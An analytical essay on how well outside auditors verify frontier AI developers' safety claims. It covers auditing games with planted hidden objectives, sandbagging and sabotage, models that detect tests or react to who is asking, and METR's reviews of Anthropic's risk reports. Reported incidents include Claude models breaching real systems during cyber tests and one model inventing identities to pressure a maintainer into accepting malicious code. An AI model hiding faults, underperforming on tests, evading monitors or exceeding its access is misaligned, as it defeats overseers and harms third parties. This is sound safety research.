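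It is hard to decide which changes to a system are big enough to invalidate an auditor's conclusion. If every small update does, the conclusion will almost never be in force, but a looser rule may keep it in force after the system has changed too much for it to apply. Software can detect that an engineer changed a threshold from 0.50 to 0.48, but a person has to judge whether the change affects the risk. A conclusion can also become outdated without any change to the system, for example if someone publishes a new jailbreak the day after the audit.

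Readers may also take a narrow conclusion for a general endorsement. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud, though auditors have promised much less. An AI developer could truthfully advertise an "independently audited" biology safeguard, and many customers would conclude the model is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks and do more to protect AI companies than people.

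Brundage and colleagues propose that every public summary state the scope and the assurance level, and that the auditor confirm the summary is fair. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Both measures help people who read the report itself. To protect those who see only the company's advertising, the auditor would need a right to object when the company overstates the result.

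## Experiments on whether auditors find known flaws

If an auditor finds nothing seriously wrong with a real model's biology safeguard, the safeguard may be sound or the auditor may have missed a fault, and the report would look the same either way. "Auditing games" are the most direct measure of whether auditors find existing flaws, because researchers plant the flaw themselves. A "red team" trains a model to have a particular flaw, and usually to conceal it. One or more "blue teams" audit the model without knowing what the flaw is, and the researchers then compare the findings with the planted flaw.

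### Human auditors

Anthropic ran an influential game in 2025, in a study called *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of the model used in that game. The red team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The red team then taught the model to act on 47 of them in order to please the reward model, and to hide that it was doing so.

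*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. This is good evidence that training data can help, but the data in this game included documents that spelled out the flaw, which few developers' data will do. Four teams is also a very small sample. Even if all four had had the same access, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

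The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set a harder problem later that year. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a blue team of three or four people to identify models that "sandbag", or perform below their real ability on tests. The red team supplied two sandbaggers and three harmless models with odd behaviours that might arouse suspicion. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

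In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would average 2.5. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and an auditor in this position could remove the fault more easily than confirm it.

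Anthropic's auditors did much better in January 2026 on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An Anthropic researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits had two hours to distinguish them from two benign models. An AI agent helped by producing about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher classified all five models correctly, a result that tossing a coin for each would produce 1 time in 32.

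Working alone, the AI agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost these examples when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Auditors who receive only a developer's average scores could easily miss a fault that is plain in the underlying records.

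### AI agents as auditors

Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot play again and there are few experts to replace them. AI agents can start over without knowing the answer, any number of times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the company's 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, which may have raised the success rates.

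Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in four models each. The four models covered every combination of two methods of planting the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, since a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses, an error rate few clients would accept from a human auditor.

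Three of the tools change the format of the conversation. With "text completion", the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With "user sampling", it writes the user's next message. With "prefilling", the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer. The agent could use these tools directly or have a second AI model write many varied prompts for them. "White-box" tools read or alter the model's activations.

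In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested a different kind of tool on the same models. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. Adding it to a new model built from the same base prompts that model to describe its own trained behaviour. The table combines the AuditBench results with Shenoy and colleagues' figures of 59% for their adapter and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool.

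| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Results of an automated set of test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used directly | Control of the conversation's format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing prompts | The same | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model | The same | 53.2% |
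| Text completion, with a second model | The same | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |
| Best earlier white-box tool | Activations | 44% |
| Introspection adapter | Weights, and variants of the same base model to train on | 59% |

Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, six points below the leading method's 59%. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text completion, which would reduce the lead to one point.

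A good tool helps little if the auditor doesn't use it well. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without the second model, it never used text completion. Some tools made the agent perform worse. Steering a model towards honesty often led the model to confess to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the red team had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Clients would therefore learn little from a firm's advertised 58% detection rate unless the firm also said which models it had tested.

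A tool may also perform poorly because of how researchers built it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved honesty-steering tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the half of AuditBench whose flaws came from synthetic documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool. But text completion with a second model had already found 83% to 87% of the behaviours in those models, which are the easier half to audit.

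### Whether questioning the model is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took one side of a long debate in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025) make the same case in more detail in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They say that testing a model only from outside mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. A model may behave differently in each setting of use, and outside tests cannot cover them all. An evaluator who can inspect the model's internal workings might find a dangerous ability in any setting.

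*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places more emphasis on what queries can do. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when stronger access is needed. It argues that queries work on any type of model and that their results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

The games support Casper and colleagues' conclusion, but give less support to the idea that auditors mainly need to see inside the model. Ordinary chat was enough to find about a third of the planted behaviours in AuditBench, and most of the best tools worked without access to the model's internals. These tools did require more access than a customer's chat window provides, because the auditor had to control the format of the conversation and send many prompts. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of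 models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to admit their flaws.

Permission to train a model may help auditors find flaws that prompting misses. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five models with hidden flaws and five matching models without them. They tried ten prompting methods on each model, with 100 answers per method, and could not tell the flawed models from the others. They then trained a small random share of each model's adjustable weights on examples that openly showed the flaw. The models that already had the flaw learned it faster than the others.

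To compare behaviours that are easy and hard to learn, Kane and colleagues divide the result of this limited training by the result of full training:

R = (score after training a fraction *p* of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

A high *R* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, sometimes claims to have run code that it did not. With 5% of the weights trained, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. An auditor would have to suspect a specific flaw before testing for it this way. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

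Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. AI agents using it found the root cause in a version of the 2025 model without seeing any training data, which weakens the case that auditors need that data. The team built the tool from a copy of the model, so an outside auditor would still need the weights. Agents did better with only the early part of the training data, which contained the invented documents, than with all of it. When they had all of it, they searched mainly in the later data, where they expected to find the cause.

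Time and computing limits can undo the benefit of any kind of access. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share one connection that limits how many requests they can send. The best black-box tools in AuditBench work by trying many prompts, so a tester on such a connection might get much less from them than Sheshadri and colleagues did.

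### Models that respond to who is asking

The claim that queries show how a system behaves in practice assumes that the model treats the auditor like any other user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, tested this assumption in August 2026 in *User awareness in frontier models*. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model the user's email address. They tested 280 user identities in four groups of 70: famous people in AI, invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The model had the same tasks for every identity, which were to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

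The average effects were small. With famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and 1.5 percentage points less confident of solving hard problems. It gave grades 0.11 points lower out of ten. Refusal rates were about the same, although Claude reasoned before answering borderline requests 10 percentage points more often.

Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Suspicion of another well-known researcher was 14 points higher than of an ordinary user. An audit under a recognisable name could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is for the public.

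When the team extended two of the tasks to 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident about their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. A full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 found similar effects, but for different people. The second-largest effect was for an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This is a concern for auditors because they often have email addresses at safety organisations.

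Zhong and colleagues mostly measured what models report about themselves and how they respond to fixed prompts, so they have not shown that a model would hide a dangerous ability from an auditor. The trend in the written reasoning is more worrying. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. Their answers still changed depending on who the user was, but an auditor who reads the reasoning will usually see no sign of this.

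### Models that recognise tests

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, whoever runs the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this awareness in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic said it still judged the model to be safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

Counting only what a model writes will miss some cases in which it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation tool on Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations, most of them from Anthropic's published safety reports. In ten of them, the tool found signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this in writing. The tool also flagged two of 50 real programming sessions inside the company, both about designing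 evaluations. The tool's descriptions are sometimes false, so these figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the audit is weaker evidence because the auditor is no longer sampling its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent trials, which would normally rule out failure rates above about 0.1%, but it recognises 90% of them as tests and would pass those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 300 trials are informative, and they rule out only failure rates above about 1%. If the model recognises every trial, the audit sets no upper limit on the failure rate. The auditor cannot correct for this without knowing what share of the trials the model recognised.

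Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points are sound. Conversations with ordinary users lack the cues that reveal a test, but for a public product they become available only after release. A sample of ordinary traffic would also include very few skilled attackers, and for a biology safeguard, the first recorded failure might already be a disaster.

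An auditor could combine the two approaches by sampling the developer's internal use of a model before release and writing tests that resemble it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for more realistic tests when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests. Signs that the model recognized it was being tested fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

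### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Auditors in an auditing game also know that the organisers have probably planted something. In a real audit, there may be no faults or several unrelated ones.

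*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether white-box tools that had helped in games also help with natural behaviour. The researchers collected odd responses by models to real users and looked for changes to the prompt that made the oddity disappear. One model, for example, misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given change would alter the model's behaviour. The agent's predictions were no more accurate with any of the three tools than when it only read the conversation.

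This result should lower confidence in success rates from games, but predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a fault. A tool might help an auditor find a problem without explaining its cause. Kane and colleagues' method is a counterexample, since it worked on both planted and natural behaviour in Qwen.

Some planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided on its own to do badly on a test might leave written reasoning that an auditor could read. But it might also resist the training that restored the planted sandbaggers' performance. No one yet knows how a 58% success rate on planted behaviours translates into the chance of finding a natural one.

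Also, the flaws in all these games were inside a model. None of the experiments tested whether an auditor would notice that a company had left a product off its list, relaxed a classifier's threshold after the test, or chosen prompts that were too easy.

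## Reviews carried out inside frontier AI companies

Since October 2025 the evaluator METR has published a series of reviews that come closer than anything else to real audits of AI safety claims. Its staff read a developer's unpublished documents, question its employees, and report whether the evidence supports the developer's public claims. Nobody planted a flaw for METR to find, as happens in an auditing game, so its findings cannot be checked against a known answer, but readers can still examine how METR reached each one. It confirmed some facts against evidence and judged the strength of the company's reasoning, but had to take a good deal on trust.

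### The pilot review, October 2025

Anthropic defines sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 was very low, though not fully negligible. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

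For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, a critique by its own stress-testing team, samples from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed a danger threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, asking it to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform in a test, and that the company was withholding nothing essential. Anthropic completed the checklist, but its answers remain confidential.

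One item on the checklist led to a correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out, which makes the monitors less useful. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic apparently had not known this when it first replied, so a reviewer who accepted that reply would have repeated an honest mistake.

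METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and the company's answers, but one interview is very weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false, METR would have needed 22 interviews with randomly chosen staff for a 90% chance of reaching someone who knew. That person would still have had to speak up.

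Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability, but METR could not directly verify them. METR considered the redactions in the public report small and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned these estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment of estimates it had taken on trust from Anthropic.

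METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly doubted whether Anthropic's tests could rule out a model that had learned to hide. Anthropic had cited its 2025 auditing game as evidence that its auditors could detect bad behaviour. METR replied that the behaviours planted in the game were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the auditors' success was weak evidence that they would catch subtler or rarer ones.

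An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then rewrote its report to address many of these objections, so the published review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic made much the same claim about a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's "misaligned" actions, meaning actions that conflict with what its developers intend, was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* drew on the unredacted report, another internal critique, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

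METR agreed again, with more reservations. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain", partly because it expected the model to recognise the tests as artificial. It also wrote that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

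Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to show that the model's abilities were limited. None of the 16 participants believed that better supporting software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, and found that five of the 16 had first given a positive answer. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR worried might have put pressure on them. Any reader could have made this comparison, because the system card was public. Even if all 16 had answered negatively from the start and were a random sample, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 17% of staff holding the opposite view.

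Other weaknesses came out only because METR asked. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the tasks a model practises on, for anything that might reward seeking power. The company told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had done a basic check of those tasks instead. It also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse on it than the report stated. That made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

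METR could read all five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. It thought each redaction was defensible but found two of the labels inexact. One passage marked as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and another marked as public safety was partly about the company's own security. Only someone who has read the hidden text can check such labels. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but did not use it. METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential details.

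METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review and recommended the first, because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. Publishing both is sound practice, because readers who saw only the final version would not know how much correction the company had needed.

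### Automated research, May 2026

METR next reviewed a section of a broader Anthropic risk report. The company claimed there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed but concluded that the report did not contain enough evidence to establish the claim.

The report again relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and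 the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

An auditor limited to yes or no would have answered yes, and readers would not have learned that the company's own case was too weak. The weakness of the case also matters for the next model, because a company that reaches the right answer by poor methods may not notice when the answer changes.

Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions this time. But the report relied heavily on evidence it did not include, such as internal tests and monitoring, and METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because readers can see where text has been redacted but not where evidence was never included.

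### Four companies at once, May 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without any human's knowledge or agreement. METR set this question itself instead of reviewing a company's answer. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

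METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. This conclusion is more informative than a rating of "low" because it includes what could happen and what would limit it.

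The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on the Opus 4.6 review, over which Anthropic held a veto. But they controlled which non-public information about them METR could disclose, and each could withdraw without public notice at any point before approving any disclosure. METR had prepared a private report for each company by then, so a company could apparently have read its results and withdrawn, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did so.

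METR acknowledged compromises in its reporting. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which of the four monitored its agents least carefully. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

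### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second full risk report, a 186-page document, in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating partly by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely.

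Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part on 20 October in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have employee-level access because they had started before Anthropic offered it to outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

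Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was indeed probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Agreement based mostly on the models' limited abilities won't last long, because each stronger model needs a new assessment and METR found the methods for making one inadequate.

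In November, METR returned to the subject of automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's access to the private version of the report made a difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested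 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was literally consistent with that indicator, so an auditor who checked only whether it was true might have passed it.

### The speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026

METR published a separate study of that speed-up on the same day. The speed-up matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to test each model before the next one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October, and that they held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

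Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined staffing figures, employee surveys, training compute records, and internal test results for released and unreleased models. The team did not try the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa reports that it had not asked to.

Most of the team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were likely improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and fell to 1.4 when models from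 all developers were included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was substantially uncertain. Staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Individual speedups may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount, because an employee who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for a training run.

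Readers cannot retrace most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed what it had seen but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

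Anthropic's reason has merit, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing methods for it could increase the danger. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic decided what to remove from a review of its own risk, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. A second reviewer could read the same evidence under the same terms and report whether it supports METR's estimate, without revealing anything to competitors.

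Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway through the review by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. Still, an auditor cannot promise to follow the evidence if its client can cancel a check in progress.

News reports left out more detail. AP (2026) reported in its opening line that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without METR's "likely" or its restriction to well-specified tasks.

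### Confirmed, judged and taken on trust

| Review | Facts METR confirmed | Reasoning METR judged | What METR took on trust or left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | The public report marked its redactions accurately | Risk very low: agreed; some tests less reliable than claimed | Computing estimates; most checklist answers |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Five survey answers had changed; contents of the redacted passages | Risk very low: agreed; uncertain whether the model could hide bad goals | Private explanations that settled some objections |
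| Automated research, May 2026 | A missing survey answer counted as "no" | Conclusion right, evidence inadequate | Whether Anthropic left out the right evidence |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Abilities of internal models, from METR's own tests | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | Companies' accounts of their internal use and monitoring of AI |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Very little beyond what the internal report contained | Risk probably low, report far from adequate | The report's factual statements |
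| Research speed, November 2026 | Trend in benchmark scores, recalculated from internal data | About twice as fast; mostly because of AI | Accuracy of the company's records; its division of computing power |

The middle column is the strongest. METR was good at finding weak arguments, often from the company's own text alone. It independently confirmed fewer facts, and several of those concern what a document contains. Most of this work would probably rank near the bottom of the AI Assurance Levels, although the November team had better access than such a ranking suggests.

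METR's reviews led Anthropic to change its text several times, but in all five reviews of the company's risk claims, METR agreed that risk was low or very low. The risk may have been low, though METR often based its agreement on something other than the company's argument, such as a model's limited abilities or weeks of public use without a major incident. These five agreements are weak evidence that METR would have recognised a high risk, because it has not yet reviewed a case where the risk was known to be high.

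### The missing biology classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers missed the chats of contractors who supply the human feedback that the company uses in training. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. According to the report, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating for the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

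METR was reviewing Anthropic's safety claims for much of that period. It carried out the pilot between August and October 2025, then the Opus 4.6 review and the assessment of four companies in February and March 2026. None of these would normally have revealed the gap, because they all concerned what a model might do on its own. METR noted in the pilot that Anthropic's report was not meant to cover risks such as helping novices produce biological weapons. A reader who knew only that an independent evaluator had reviewed Anthropic's safety report could easily have assumed that the report covered those risks.

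Even with the right scope, a review based on documents probably could not have found the biology gap, since Anthropic's documents would have described the coverage that the company believed it had. A reviewer might have found it by asking for evidence that the classifiers ran on every channel, including contractors' tools. Somebody would then have had to look, as somebody did when METR asked about training pressure on the chain of thought. METR did spot incomplete coverage in a safeguard that was within its scope. In March 2026, while the biology gap was still open, it recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%.

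The surest method would have been for an auditor to compare the total number of exchanges in server records with the number of classifier verdicts, and ask about the difference. A random sample of exchanges would also have worked. Even if contractors' chats made up only one in a thousand of the company's exchanges, a sample of 3,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, which would have had no verdict attached.

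For both methods, the auditor needs a complete record of the traffic from a source other than the team that runs the classifiers. If that team had forgotten about the contractors, its list of channels and its sample would both have omitted them. This completeness problem can arise without any deception, when everybody believes an incomplete list is complete.

### Incidents that the first search missed

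Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it looked for its own accidents. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

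That set of transcripts was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff discovered the missing ones in August while gathering material to share with METR, and that these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic looked again because of METR's request, although METR did not find the incident itself. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, although it relies on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models.

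The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review of that model, METR had based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. That statement was still accurate, because the January incident happened in a test before release, but neither METR nor, apparently, Anthropic knew about it at the time. In the pilot review, METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

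Outside evaluators can cause incidents too. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that in one case the model invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute itself disclosed the problem in August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. In October, Anthropic published its own analysis alongside an independent report, so readers can at least compare two accounts of the same events.

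METR has also begun to investigate incidents directly, with a brief independent inquiry into how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's president described the incident to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, in Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. Such an inquiry starts from a known event, so investigators can reconstruct what the agents did instead of estimating what they might do. It cannot show how many similar events went unnoticed, and it does not establish whether the company has fixed the cause. In a separate exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified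 this.

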